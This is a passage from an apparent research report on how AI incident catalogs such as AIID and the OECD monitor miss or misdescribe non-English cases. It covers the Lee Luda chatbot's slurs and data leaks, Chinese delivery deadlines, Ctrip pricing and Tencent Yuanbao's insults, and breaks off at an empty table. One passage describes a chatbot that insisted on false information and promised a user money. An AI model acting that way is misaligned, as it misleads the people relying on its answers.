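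The register lets a reviewer run one search instead of seven. The court collection may also contain cases that never made the news. But merging the seven collections can't recover an incident that all of them missed, and finding nothing among the 25,824 records isn't equivalent to seven independent failures to find a case. The website is available in German as well as English, which makes the records easier for Germans to use but doesn't add any German incidents. Its confidential reporting form could bring in new cases if people outside the English-speaking world use it.

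### Studies that rely on the catalogs

Research based on the catalogs has the same gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that the catalogs they merged over-represent large, English-speaking companies. This probably has a limited effect on their main result, which concerns whether companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. English-language media follow most of these companies closely, though their failures in Korea or Brazil could still be missing from the catalogs.

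The limit matters more for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,331 incidents involving children to find out which harms are most common. AIM supplied 1,143 of these, AIAAIC 141 and AIID 47. Jiao and colleagues note that their sources are mostly in English and that they did not record each incident's country or region. Readers therefore can't check whether the same harms are the most common outside English-speaking countries. Jiao and colleagues cite Reuters for the Almendralejo case, one of three they describe in detail.

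Studies that don't use incident catalogs can also be limited to English sources. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) aims to compare how news media in different parts of the world report on AI's dangers. Its final sample had 42,853 articles from 168 news sites in 27 countries, all in English. The researchers searched for 41 English keywords in GDELT, a database that covers news in many languages. For countries where most people read the news in another language, the sample includes only what English-language outlets published.

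Mengesha and colleagues suggest dealing with such biases by comparing trends over time, because the error cancels out if a catalog misses the same proportion of incidents every year. The language bias, however, has changed over time. A comparison of AIID's Balkan incidents from 2021, when it accepted only English reports, with those from 2026 would probably show a steep rise, and part of that rise would come from the editors' searches.

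## Lee Luda: a Korean chatbot that the catalog records only in part

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, insulted minorities and reportedly gave out details from strangers' private messages. The title and summary of its entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID), Incident 106, cover only the insults.

### A chatbot that answered with real people's messages

Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched Luda on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020. The chatbot had the personality of a 20-year-old female student, and people could write to it as they would to a friend. More than 750,000 did so in the first three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Many English-language sources spell the chatbot's name Iruda.

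Scatter Lab built Luda from conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging app. It had collected them through two of its other apps, Science of Love and Text At. People gave Science of Love excerpts from their chats to get dating advice. Kim reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that the app had 2.3 million downloads in Korea and that Scatter Lab had boasted of collecting 10 billion KakaoTalk conversations through it for its AI technology.

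The Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* describes two uses of the messages. Scatter Lab trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users. It also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a response database. When someone wrote to Luda, the system replied with one of these stored messages.

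Luda's answers were sentences that real women had typed in private chats, so a stranger could receive any name or address left in the database unchanged. This made leaks much more likely than with a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which composes its answers word by word and only sometimes reproduces a passage from its training text.

The design also helps to explain the slurs. Lim reports in *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy* that Luda replied "I find that hateful" when a user asked about sexual minorities, and said Black people looked disgusting when another user asked about them. The woman who first typed "I find that hateful" may have been talking about something else. If so, the system turned her sentence into a slur by choosing it as the answer. Other messages may have been bigoted from the start. The Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association blamed poor cleaning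 and selection of the data. Users have less chance to teach a system that answers from stored messages, although one English-language headline claimed that Luda had been "taught hate speech".

### From the first complaints to the suspension

The first controversy was about people sexually harassing Luda. By January 9, 2021, the Korean press had moved on to Luda's remarks about lesbians, and some experts wanted the service to end. News emerged the next day that Scatter Lab had used people's KakaoTalk chats. Choi covered this news in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* By January 11, users of Science of Love suspected that Luda was leaking their personal information.

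Kim wrote that the chatbot had given out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers in its answers. Lim also reported that it had exposed names and addresses. *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, a later academic case study by Oh, also mentions unintended disclosures of personal details. None of the three sources gives a count of such replies, so the number of people affected is unknown.

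Scatter Lab decided to suspend the service on the afternoon of January 11, less than three weeks after the launch. It apologized for the discriminatory remarks but denied the leak. The company said it had removed names, nicknames and email addresses from the messages and deleted all numbers, including those in phone numbers and addresses. The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's data protection authority, began looking into the case with the Korea Internet & Security Agency.

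Two days later the company admitted to a different leak. It had published samples of the conversations on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and its software had failed to mask some of the names. The samples contained 100 chat sessions with about 1,700 sentences, according to Cho, in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*. Scatter Lab made the GitHub page private and offered to delete people's data if they asked, but still saw "no legal issue" in how it had obtained the chats. On January 15 it promised to discard Luda's whole database and its conversation model once the investigations were over, according to Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

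### The regulator's decision

On April 28, 2021, the commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, for eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. This was its first penalty against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, lists five violations in the two older apps:

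- collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent
- processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent
- failing to destroy the data of people who had left the services
- failing to destroy or separately store the data of people who had been inactive for over a year
- failing to inform users clearly and obtain their consent

The other three concern Luda:

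- collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent
- using KakaoTalk messages for a purpose other than the one for which the company had collected them
- publishing data on GitHub that could identify people

Scatter Lab argued that users had agreed. The privacy policies of both apps mentioned "new service development", and the company treated logging in as consent. The commission found that users could not have guessed from those words that their private messages would be used in a chatbot. Park (2021), a lawyer, gives the commission's more specific reason in the Korean-language article *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, which is that users had not agreed to a new service that might reveal their conversations to other people. As Kim pointed out, the company also lacked the consent of the other people in the chats. Many of them may never have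 heard of Science of Love.

Yonhap reported that Scatter Lab had collected data on 120,000 children under 14 through Science of Love, 48,000 through Text At and 39,000 through Luda. The total is 207,000, or fewer if some children used more than one service. This count is separate from the 600,000 people whose messages trained the chatbot, though some children may be in both groups.

The commission also found that Scatter Lab had not deleted or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses before it trained the algorithms. This seems to contradict the company's claim in January that it had removed them, and makes the reports of leaks in Luda's answers more credible. None of the eight violations Jo lists is specifically about Luda disclosing one person's address to another, though according to Park's summary, the commission also objected to the unmasked messages in the response database. Someone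 searching the decision for a chatbot that leaked personal data would have to look under consent and pseudonymization, the masking of details that identify people.

English accounts of the decision also differ on details that affect how serious the GitHub leak was. The commission found 1,431 messages there, posted between October 2019 and January 2021, with 22 names and 34 locations. The Future of Privacy Forum wrote that the locations excluded districts and neighborhoods. According to Park's Korean text and the English version of Jo's article, the locations were recorded at that level. The two Korean accounts are probably right. An acquaintance might recognize two people from a first name, a neighborhood and the fact that they were lovers, but usually not from a first name and a large city.

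### The lawsuit and the relaunch

People whose chats Scatter Lab had used also sued. By the evening of January 21, 2021, 286 had signed up for a joint lawsuit, Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favor on June 12, 2025.

Scatter Lab argued that it had masked the data well enough and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research, which would have exempted it from asking for consent. Other AI developers might use the same arguments. The court rejected both, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. It awarded each person between 100,000 and 400,000 won, or about $73 to $290. The company appealed, as Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. Hogan Lovells still listed the case as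 under appeal in April 2026, and no ruling appears to have been reported since.

Scatter Lab later brought Luda back. Its chief executive was already planning the return in August 2021, when he gave the interview in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chae, 2021). The company now says on its recruitment page that Luda has had about 2 million users and more than a billion conversations. It launched another AI service, the interactive story platform Zeta, in spring 2024.

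### Four failure modes in one incident

At least four things went wrong, and each of them could happen without the others.

**Learned abuse** means that a chatbot picks up insults from its data or users. Luda's remarks about lesbians, Black people and disabled people fit this category. The sexual harassment of Luda doesn't, because users did it to the chatbot. The harassment was, however, the first part of the story to attract attention.

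**Disclosure of training data** means that a system reveals personal details from the text used to build it. This covers the names, addresses and account numbers in Luda's replies, although they came from the response database, which was separate from the larger set of messages used to train the algorithms. The distinction makes little difference to the person whose address appeared, but it matters when comparing Luda with a newer chatbot, because Luda could leak an address by looking up a stored message, without a model having memorized anything.

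**Use of data without consent** happened before the chatbot said anything. Scatter Lab used private messages for a purpose that their senders hadn't agreed to, and this would be true even if every reply had been polite and free of names. A clear consent form signed by all 600,000 users would not have prevented Luda from sending one of their addresses to a stranger.

Failed anonymization contributed to the leaks in Luda's replies and also caused harm on its own. The GitHub files were public for more than a year before Luda launched, and anyone could read them without talking to a chatbot.

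These differences affect what a catalog should record. The GitHub leak might not qualify for AIID by itself, since it resulted from people publishing badly masked files. The leaks in Luda's replies clearly qualify, because the system selected and sent the messages. A short summary with room for only one of the three privacy failures should describe the leaks in Luda's replies.

### What Incident 106 says

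The English version of the AI Incident Database entry, *Korean Chatbot Luda Made Offensive Remarks towards Minority Groups*, reports in a one-sentence summary that screenshots showed the chatbot using derogatory and bigoted language about lesbians, Black people and people with disabilities. Neither the title nor the summary mentions privacy, personal data or KakaoTalk.

The labels don't fill the gap. On August 31, 2026, the entry had labels from three classification schemes:

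- The MIT scheme, which software applied, put the incident under "Exposure to toxic content". The scheme also has a category for privacy and security, but the entry has only one label from it. The incident's cause was "unintentional", which fits the slurs but not the company's decision to reuse people's chats.
- The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme showed only a goal, "Chatbot". It showed no technical failure at all, so a reader could not find Luda through a label such as inadequate anonymization. The public page may not display everything in the downloadable database, where the label could still exist.
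- The third scheme, CSETv1, recorded a "special interest intangible harm" without saying what it was. It dated the incident to January 2021, when the complaints arose, whereas the main entry used the launch date in December.

The list of harmed parties has a similar gap. In January 2026 it named Korean users of Facebook Messenger, gender minorities and people with disabilities. By the end of August it also named Luda's users, chatbot users in general and the South Korean public. Neither version named the users of Science of Love and Text At, whose messages Luda was sending to strangers.

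The August copy is the Japanese version of the AI Incident Database page, *韓国のチャットボット「ルダ」が韓国の少数民族グループに対して侮辱的な発言をしたと報じられている*. Its machine-translated title narrows the case further by rendering "minority groups" as a Japanese phrase for ethnic minorities. This leaves out lesbians and disabled people, though the summary still mentions them. Readers can now see the entry in Japanese, but all eleven of its reports come from English-language pages.

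### What a search of titles and summaries would miss

Suppose a company's new chatbot reveals customers' addresses from old messages, and a researcher wants to know whether this has happened before. She searches AIID's titles and summaries for "personal data", "privacy", "leak", "address" and "consent", but doesn't find Luda because its title and summary contain none of these words. If she searches for "chatbot" instead, she will find Luda among many others, but the summary gives her no reason to read further. She might even count it as a case of hate speech and rule it out.

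Some automated searches have the same weakness. Mengesha and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to judge whether each incident in AIID matches a question. By default, the tool gives the model only the title, the description and the names of the developer, the deployer and the harmed parties. For a question about how many chatbots had revealed someone's personal data, those fields in Luda's record contain nothing relevant.

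Under its instructions, the model should answer "indeterminate" instead of "false" when in doubt, and the tool then keeps the incident as a partial match that a person can check. But a description that is entirely about bigoted language gives very little reason for doubt, so the model would probably reject Luda.

The tool also has an optional setting that adds up to 4,000 characters from the first attached report that contains text. If the tool follows the order on the August page, that report is a *Vice* article that opens with Luda's racist and homophobic remarks. The added text would cover the privacy problems only if the article mentions them early enough. Yonhap's story about the fine is the last of the eleven reports, so the tool would not include it. Mengesha and colleagues designed the tool to estimate a minimum number of harms, and a missed case matters less for that purpose than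 for a claim of novelty.

### What the attached reports add

AIID includes Luda and has information about the privacy breach. At least six of the eleven reports mention data or privacy in their titles or opening lines. One is about the joint lawsuit, and another is Yonhap's report on the fine, whose headline includes the phrase "massive personal data breach". Anyone who searched the full text of the reports for "personal information" would find the case quickly.

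Yonhap's article alone covers the missing consent, the names and phone numbers that Scatter Lab failed to remove, and the database of women's messages. It doesn't mention GitHub or describe any reply that contained an address. The table compares what a reader would learn from the entry and from that report.

| Failure mode | Title, summary and labels of Incident 106 | Yonhap's report on the fine |
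|---|---|---|
| Learned abuse | Yes | Yes, briefly |
| Disclosure of training data | No | In part: says that Luda sent people's stored messages, but not that they included addresses |
| Use of data without consent | No | Yes |
| Failed anonymization | No | In part: covers the training data but not GitHub |

Language doesn't explain this partial entry very well, at least not directly, because the facts were available in English in reports that AIID had already collected. A likelier explanation is that the summary followed the first stories in the international media. *Vice*, *The Guardian* and *The Next Web* all led with the hate speech. *Vice* published its article after the shutdown, when Korean newspapers were already reporting the suspected leak. Most of the attached news stories with data collection in the headline came from the English services of Korean outlets, although the American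 magazine *Slate* also ran one. Foreign editors' interests in the first few days may have shaped how the catalog described the case for years.

Length doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. Luda's description uses fewer than 200 of the roughly 500 characters that AIID recommends, so an editor could add within that length that the chatbot reportedly revealed names and addresses from private messages. That addition would also make the case visible to Mengesha and colleagues' tool in its default setting.

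Edits to the entry between January and August 2026 expanded the list of harmed parties, added a third editor's name and reduced the number of reports from 13 to 11. One of the two removed reports was a *Korea Herald* article whose subheading mentioned the sexual harassment of Luda. The Goals, Methods, and Failures label still quotes that subheading as its evidence, although the article is no longer on the page. None of the edits added the privacy breach to the summary.

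The entry is also out of date. As of August 31, 2026, all eleven of its reports were from 2021, so they covered the commission's fine but not the court's judgment of June 2025. The judgment would be especially useful to someone checking for precedents, because it dealt with whether a developer can call chatbot training scientific research.

### The order to destroy Alipay's model

In January 2025 the Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay, a Chinese payment service, to destroy a model it had built with data on users of the South Korean service Kakao Pay. The commission had not ordered this in the Luda case, where Scatter Lab offered to discard its model before the commission reached a decision.

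Kakao Pay gave Alipay data on about 40.45 million people between June 2019 and May 2024, including their phone numbers and email addresses. Alipay used it to develop a score for Apple that estimated how likely each customer was to default on a payment, though many of them didn't use Apple's services. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the commission fined Kakao Pay 5.96 billion won and that the Seoul Administrative Court upheld the penalty on June 11, 2026. As in Luda's case, the dispute was about consent. People had agreed to let Kakao Pay use their data to identify them and process payments, and the court held that this didn't cover the score.

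Nobody appears to have published a dated check of whether AIID, AIM or AIAAIC lists the case, so it is too early to call it missing. A search should include the names of all three companies, because an English-speaking editor might have filed the case under Apple.

Whether the case is included would also depend on each catalog's definitions. The case seems to fit AIM because it is a rights violation in the development of an AI system. It fits AIID less clearly, since Kakao Pay itself handed over the data and no AI system caused the transfer. An editor who read the decision in Korean could still reasonably leave it out.

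A story's wording could matter too. Sung's English-language article describes a "calculation model" for a customer score and never mentions artificial intelligence or the order to destroy the model. A story worded this way might not get an AI tag, so AIM could easily miss it in any language.

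## Failures reported mainly in Chinese

Whether a failure in China reaches an incident catalog seems to depend more on the story's appeal abroad than on how much harm the failure did. Chinese delivery apps set deadlines that pushed riders into dangerous driving, and some riders died in accidents. The travel site Ctrip charged a regular customer about twice the hotel's price for a room. A chatbot gave a man false information about a university and promised him money if the information was wrong. Another chatbot, Tencent's Yuanbao, insulted people who had asked it for help.

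| Failure | OECD monitor (AIM) | AI Incident Database (AIID) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery deadlines | Entries dated September 2020, October 2020 and November 2021 | No entry found on December 6, 2026 |
| Ctrip's hotel price | Entry dated July 2021 | No entry found on December 6, 2026 |
| Chatbot's promise of money | No dated check | No dated check |
| Yuanbao's insult, January 2026 | Entry dated January 2026 | Incident 1382 |
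| Yuanbao's insult, February 2026 | Entry dated February 2026 | Not mentioned in Incident 1382 on November 19, 2026 |

The two "no entry found" results come from web searches, which miss pages the search engine hasn't indexed. A search of AIID's full download would be better evidence. The same web searches returned no pages at all from the AIAAIC Repository, so they don't show whether AIAAIC lists the riders or Ctrip.

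### Delivery riders and their deadlines

Meituan and Ele.me control almost 98 percent of China's food delivery market, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). Their software sets a delivery time for each order, and a rider who misses it risks a bad review, lower pay and eventually losing the job.

On September 8, 2020, the magazine Renwu ("People") published a six-month investigation called "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System". One Shanghai rider told Renwu that he rode against traffic on almost every order because it saved him five minutes each time. Another estimated that he would complete only half as many orders a day if he obeyed the traffic rules. The magazine also reported that Chengdu police recorded 196 accidents involving riders in seven months of 2018, with 155 deaths and injuries.

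These figures show that the work was dangerous, but they don't separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the growing number of riders. The best evidence on that point is the opinion of Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who had studied the riders since 2017 and told Renwu that shorter delivery times were definitely the main reason for the rise in accidents.

The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm* described the riders' anger in English in August 2019, a year before Renwu's article. Caixin (2020), a Chinese business outlet, reported Renwu's findings in English two days after they appeared. By then Meituan had apologized and promised riders eight more minutes per delivery. Chuang (2020), a left-wing journal, later published a translation and noted that the original link had 3.16 million views on the social network Weibo alone.

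The reporting had lasting effects. A year later, Meituan explained how it calculated delivery times and promised riders extra time in abnormal conditions such as sudden surges in orders (Caixin, 2021). The Carnegie Endowment credits riders, journalists and academics with helping to shape part of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, the world's first. After a 55-year-old rider collapsed and died in Hangzhou in September 2024, both companies decided to force riders offline when they had worked too long (Caixin, *China's Food Delivery Giants to Introduce Mandatory Rest Breaks for Riders*, 2024).

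AIM has at least three entries on the riders. The first, OECD's *Food Delivery Algorithms Linked to Rider Injuries and Unsafe Working Conditions* (2020), covers the accidents, the public anger and the companies' small concessions. It is dated September 7, a day before the article that caused the anger was published. OECD's *Food Delivery Platform Algorithms Cause Harm to Riders and Consumers* (2020) followed in October.

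The third, OECD's *AI Delivery Algorithms Cause Harm to Chinese Food Couriers* (2021), adds a separate failure, automatic fines for deliveries that were not late. It probably draws on an Agence France-Presse story that The Star also published as *Battle the algorithms* (2021). In that story, Zhuang Zhenhua delivers a meal exactly on time and marks it complete in Meituan's app, but a glitch records him as late and the app takes half of what he earned.

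The riders' story has no single event at its center, which is a likelier reason for the lack of an AIID entry than language, given how much had appeared in English. Renwu's article includes a crash in Xi'an on July 28, 2020, in which one truck ran into the back of another and a rider died, but nobody could easily show that a delivery deadline had caused it. The evidence against the algorithm comes from a pattern across many accidents, which doesn't fit naturally into a catalog of individual events.

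The same failure mode has since been reported outside China. In July 2026, AIM added OECD's *AI-Driven Delivery Platform Keeta Denounced for Unsafe Speed Pressures on Workers* (2026), which describes a complaint to Brazil's Ministry of Labor that Meituan-owned Keeta used alerts and incentives to make couriers in São Paulo go faster. A researcher who checked only AIID and found nothing similar might call this a new kind of failure, although Renwu had described it in China almost six years earlier.

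### Ctrip and the price of a hotel room

Chinese has a set phrase, 大数据杀熟 (*dashuju shashu*), for using big data to overcharge regular customers. An app infers from people's past behavior that they will pay more, and raises the price. In *Big Data Swindling*, Chen translates the phrase as "big data swindling" and "big data backstabbing". Neither translation contains "AI" or "algorithm", so an English search for those words could miss a case.

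In July 2020 a customer surnamed Hu paid Ctrip nearly 2,900 yuan (about $415) for a lake-view room at a Hilton hotel, Sixth Tone reports. The invoice she got at checkout showed just under 1,400 yuan, and Hu, a longstanding, high-tier customer, sued.

A district court in Shaoxing ruled for Hu in July 2021. It found that Ctrip's parent company, Trip.com, had engaged in price discrimination, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trip.com ordered to make exception to privacy policy in lawsuit*, published in English the following week. The court also ordered the company either to let Hu use its services without accepting its privacy policy or to stop collecting unnecessary data about her.

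Trip.com lost again on appeal in January 2022, apparently on different grounds. Caixin's *Trip.com Loses Lawsuit Over Undisclosed Third-Party Bookings* (2022) reports that the fraud was not telling Hu she was buying the room from a third-party agent. The appeal court also criticized Trip.com for allowing price gouging on its platform. Neither the agent's high price nor Trip.com's failure to disclose the agent establishes that an algorithm recognized Hu as a loyal customer and charged her more for it.

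Accounts of the award differ too. Sixth Tone reports nearly 4,800 yuan and Caixin reports 6,045.48 yuan. The higher figure fits a refund of the roughly 1,500 yuan overcharge plus three times that amount in compensation. The lower figure may be the first court's award.

*From Consumer Rights to Personal Information Protection* (2024), a Chinese-language law article by Wen and Zhu, explains that Chinese courts often avoid the question of the algorithm. Judges tend to ask instead whether the price was reasonable, and treat one far above the market price as fraud. The article cites an appeal judgment from Shaoxing, apparently the one in Hu's case. It adds that customers very rarely win, because they can't see how the platform set the price and the company can always say that prices change from moment to moment.

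That defense worked against a customer surnamed Liu, who paid a 4.1 yuan delivery fee for a tuna sandwich and a drink in July 2018. A colleague placed the same order to the same room 13 minutes later and paid 3.1 yuan. Huanqiu's *How Should You Defend Your Rights Against "Big Data Swindling"?* (2021), also in Chinese, reports that the court refused to treat the two fees as comparable because Liu and the colleague had ordered at different times.

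AIM's entry, OECD's *Ctrip Penalized for AI-Driven Price Discrimination Against Loyal Customer* (2021), does not mention this uncertainty. Its summary states as fact that Ctrip used big data analytics to overcharge Hu. That was a fair reading of the first ruling, but the appeal came six months later, far outside AIM's four-day window for adding articles. On November 24, 2026, the entry still had the original account, so it includes a failure mode that the later record supports only weakly. Anyone looking for a precedent for algorithmic price discrimination would need to read the appeal judgment before relying on the entry.

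Lawyers and journalists often cite Hu's case as the first in which a Chinese court recognized price discrimination based on big data. Consumers had complained about the practice before then. In March 2019, TechNode (2019) reported in English on a Beijing Consumers Association survey in which about 57 percent of those interviewed said they had experienced it. Ctrip, one of the companies suspected of the practice, denied it.

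Two recent events at Ctrip (Trip.com) concerned how the company treated hotels, not what it charged loyal customers. In March 2026 it withdrew "AI Business Assistant", an automated pricing tool for hotels, according to MLex's *China's Ctrip to remove hotel-pricing tool amid regulatory scrutiny of OTA practices* (2026). In July China's market regulator penalized Trip.com for abusing its dominant position. According to Slaughter and May, the decision concerned exclusive contracts and demands that hotels give Trip.com the lowest price.

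### A chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a man asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan, roughly $14,000, if it was wrong. It also suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed, according to Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. The court reasoned that an AI system has no legal capacity to make a promise, so the chatbot's offer did not bind the company. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* explains that the court also treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so the user had to show fault and harm. The company had met its duty of care by using common techniques to improve accuracy and by warning people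 that answers might be wrong.

The earliest English account seems to come from the lawyers Song and Wang (2026), whose *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* appeared on a Chinese website on January 12. The English-language press followed at the end of the month. A version that CTILS (2026) released in February under the same title dates the ruling to December 2025, while Liang dates it to January 2026. MLex's *China court weighs liability in first generative AI 'hallucination' dispute* (2026) calls the defendant "an unidentified technology company". Without a company name or an agreed date, an editor would have trouble telling whether two reports describe the same case.

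According to MLex, the Chinese judiciary called the Hangzhou case the country's first infringement dispute over a generative AI hallucination. It may well be a first for Chinese law, but operators had refused to honor their chatbots' promises before. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about refunds.

Nobody appears to have published a dated check of the catalogs for this case. AIM holds some Chinese rulings. OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025) covers a user who had to pay 50,000 yuan for generating and sharing images of a copyrighted character. OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026) covers two companies in Hangzhou whose writing tools produced fake recommendations for a social media platform. The harm in both cases is easy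 to identify because the court awarded damages. The man who asked about the university lost his case, and the people who maintain a catalog could reasonably decide that nobody had been hurt.

### Yuanbao's insults

In early January 2026, a user of Xiaohongshu, a social network known in English as RedNote, posted screenshots of a conversation in which he had asked Yuanbao for help with some code. Yuanbao replied in part, "Why are you so annoying?" (English translation from Li, *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*, January 6, 2026).

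After Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao insulted a user, people wondered whether a human had typed the reply. Yuanbao had attracted attention in December for replies so personable that some users suspected Tencent's staff of writing them. Tencent told the user that its logs showed no human reply and called the insult a rare abnormal output. English readers got that explanation through a machine translation from Zhitongcaijing (2026), which renders the chatbot's name literally, so the user appears to have been insulted while "using Tencent ingots". A search for "Yuanbao" would not match that phrase.

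Both catalogs recorded the case, which began on a Chinese social network. AIM's entry, OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026), is dated January 4. The Japanese version of AIID's record, AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1382*, had a single report on November 19, from the American outlet *Business Insider*.

Yuanbao produced another insult within weeks. A user in Xi'an had asked it for several changes to a New Year greeting image, and the next version contained the insult. Tencent apologized and blamed the way the model had handled a long conversation, according to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026). AIM has a separate entry for the second insult, OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026). AIID's editors could list it as a variant of the first, Incident 1382,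 but that incident's page showed no variants in November. AIID may have a separate record of the second insult.

### Why the bus advertisement traveled

In November 2018, a camera system at a crossing in Ningbo mistook a face on a bus advertisement for a pedestrian's (AIID Incident 36). The face was that of Dong Mingzhu, the head of China's largest air-conditioner maker. A public screen then displayed her picture with a notice that she had crossed on a red light. Engadget (2018) reported that the screen also showed her government ID number and the wrong surname. The police deleted the offense and said they had upgraded the system.

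It is unusually easy to trace how this story reached English-language news. Someone posted a photo of the screen on Weibo, and Shen wrote about it for Abacus, an English-language technology site in Hong Kong. The Verge's *Chinese facial recognition system mistakes a face on a bus* (2018) credits Abacus with reporting it first. The AI Incident Database's *Dong Mingzhu* page lists 24 reports of the incident, including the BBC's *Chinese AI caught out by face in bus ad* (2018).

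According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident is more likely to enter a catalog if it is acute, dramatic, new and clearly about AI, and if the victim is an individual with money and the means to be heard. Dong's case has nearly all of these features. The photo also made the mistake obvious to people who couldn't read the text on the screen, and the story suited foreign editors' existing interest in Chinese surveillance and its absurdities.

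The riders' case has few of these features. Its victims were poorly paid, the harm built up over years, and understanding it took a long article about deadlines and penalties. Yet riders were losing their lives, while the screen at a crossing only briefly embarrassed Dong, a rich businesswoman. Yuanbao's first insult is more like Dong's case, because it had one victim, a screenshot, and a joke that still worked in translation.

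Richards and colleagues found that one prolific contributor often submits many of the reports on an incident, so the 24 reports aren't a reliable measure of how much attention Dong's case received. The difference between Dong's 24 reports and Yuanbao's one may partly reflect who was contributing to AIID at the time.

Having the Ningbo case in the catalog has been useful. McGregor and Varela compare it to Incident 171, in which a license plate camera misread the word "KNITTER" on a woman's shirt and a driver was fined. In both cases, the software mistook something that resembled its target for the target itself. A researcher who finds a third example could look up the Ningbo case and see that the failure mode was already known.

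### Where the Chinese record is kept

Company notices often appear first, and often in places that news searches don't cover. Tencent, for example, explained the January insult in a reply to a user on Xiaohongshu. Such a notice can be the only evidence that a model, not a person, produced the output, so the case would be much harder to classify if the notice were lost.

Court records last longer and go into more detail. Wen and Zhu cite judgments from Shaoxing, Changsha and Shanghai through China Judgments Online, the official website for court decisions. Each judgment has a case number that stays the same even if journalists spell the company's name differently. The number of the Shaoxing appeal, (2021)浙06民终3129号, gives the year, the court and the type of case. The site does not include every judgment, though, and courts can withdraw judgments after publishing them.

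Chinese courts also select some disputes as "typical cases" (典型案例) and publish summaries to guide other judges and the public. The summaries are useful to researchers because they explain what was at stake. But courts choose the cases for their legal lessons, not to give a fair sample of failures, and the summaries often omit the parties' names. The developer of the Hangzhou chatbot, for example, remains anonymous even though lawyers have discussed the case widely.

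China's internet regulator runs campaigns against particular kinds of misconduct and announces them in public notices. One campaign on platform algorithms, which began in November 2024, covered the pressure on delivery riders and higher prices for regular customers. These notices are good evidence that officials considered a kind of failure common, but they usually don't identify a particular event with a date and a victim, which a catalog entry needs.

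No Chinese-language counterpart to AIID seems to have become a standard reference for researchers abroad. Law articles partly fill the gap because their footnotes collect cases that newspapers covered separately or not at all. A researcher studying price discrimination could start from several disputes in Wen and Zhu's references, including some that the customer lost. A collection built from English-language news would probably include Hu's win but not Liu's loss in the one-yuan case.

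### What censorship and deletion hide

A search in Chinese can find failures that foreign editors ignored, but not those whose records the authorities have removed. *The Nation* reported that news of labor action in China is quickly subject to censorship. A strike by the riders over an algorithm's pay rules may therefore leave fewer traces than a customer's complaint about a hotel bill, even if the strike involved far more people.

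Search results don't show that an article has been deleted, so someone searching from Beijing or London may not know that anything is missing. People who saw the article at the time may remember it, but a researcher searching three years later will find only the articles that are still available.

Deletion can also make a catalog look more complete than it is. Suppose Chinese media and social networks reported 100 AI incidents in a year, and censors or the publishers themselves removed every account of 40 of them. A catalog lists 12 of the remaining 60 and none of the deleted 40. A researcher who sampled the surviving record would estimate the catalog's coverage at 20 percent, even though it included only 12 percent of the incidents originally reported.

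A personal website hosts the Chinese text of Renwu's investigation, and Chuang has translated it into English, so the account no longer depends on the magazine's own page. AIID's stored copy of a Chinese article could also outlast the original. For a sensitive story, the only version left may be an English translation or a copy outside mainland China, which a search limited to Chinese websites would miss.

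Some failures that embarrass the authorities or large companies become public despite censorship. Renwu's article reached millions of people, and the government addressed the riders' complaints in its own rules. The Ningbo police admitted their camera's mistake. The Carnegie Endowment describes the Communist Party as the final judge of what counts as a problem, but says it also responds to public pressure. An empty Chinese-language search is therefore more informative about some failures than others. Finding nothing about an overpriced hotel room is modest evidence that nothing was reported, since customers, courts and consumer groups can all speak fairly openly about it, but finding nothing about a scheduling algorithm that set off a strike is hardly any evidence.

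## Failures reported mainly in Japanese

Japanese public bodies often publish long reviews of failures in their services, and these reviews can contradict the first news stories. In July 2023, media in Japan and abroad suggested that officials in Mie Prefecture had left a four-year-old girl with her mother because of an AI score, and that the girl had died as a result. Eight months later, a review committee found that the officials had hardly used the score. An editor's decision about whether to include her death in a catalog of AI incidents depends on which account the editor reads and what the editor counts as a cause.

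The table also includes a job site that sold predictions about students and a national child-protection tool that the government shelved.

| Case | In English by | AI Incident Database (AIID) | OECD monitor (AIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
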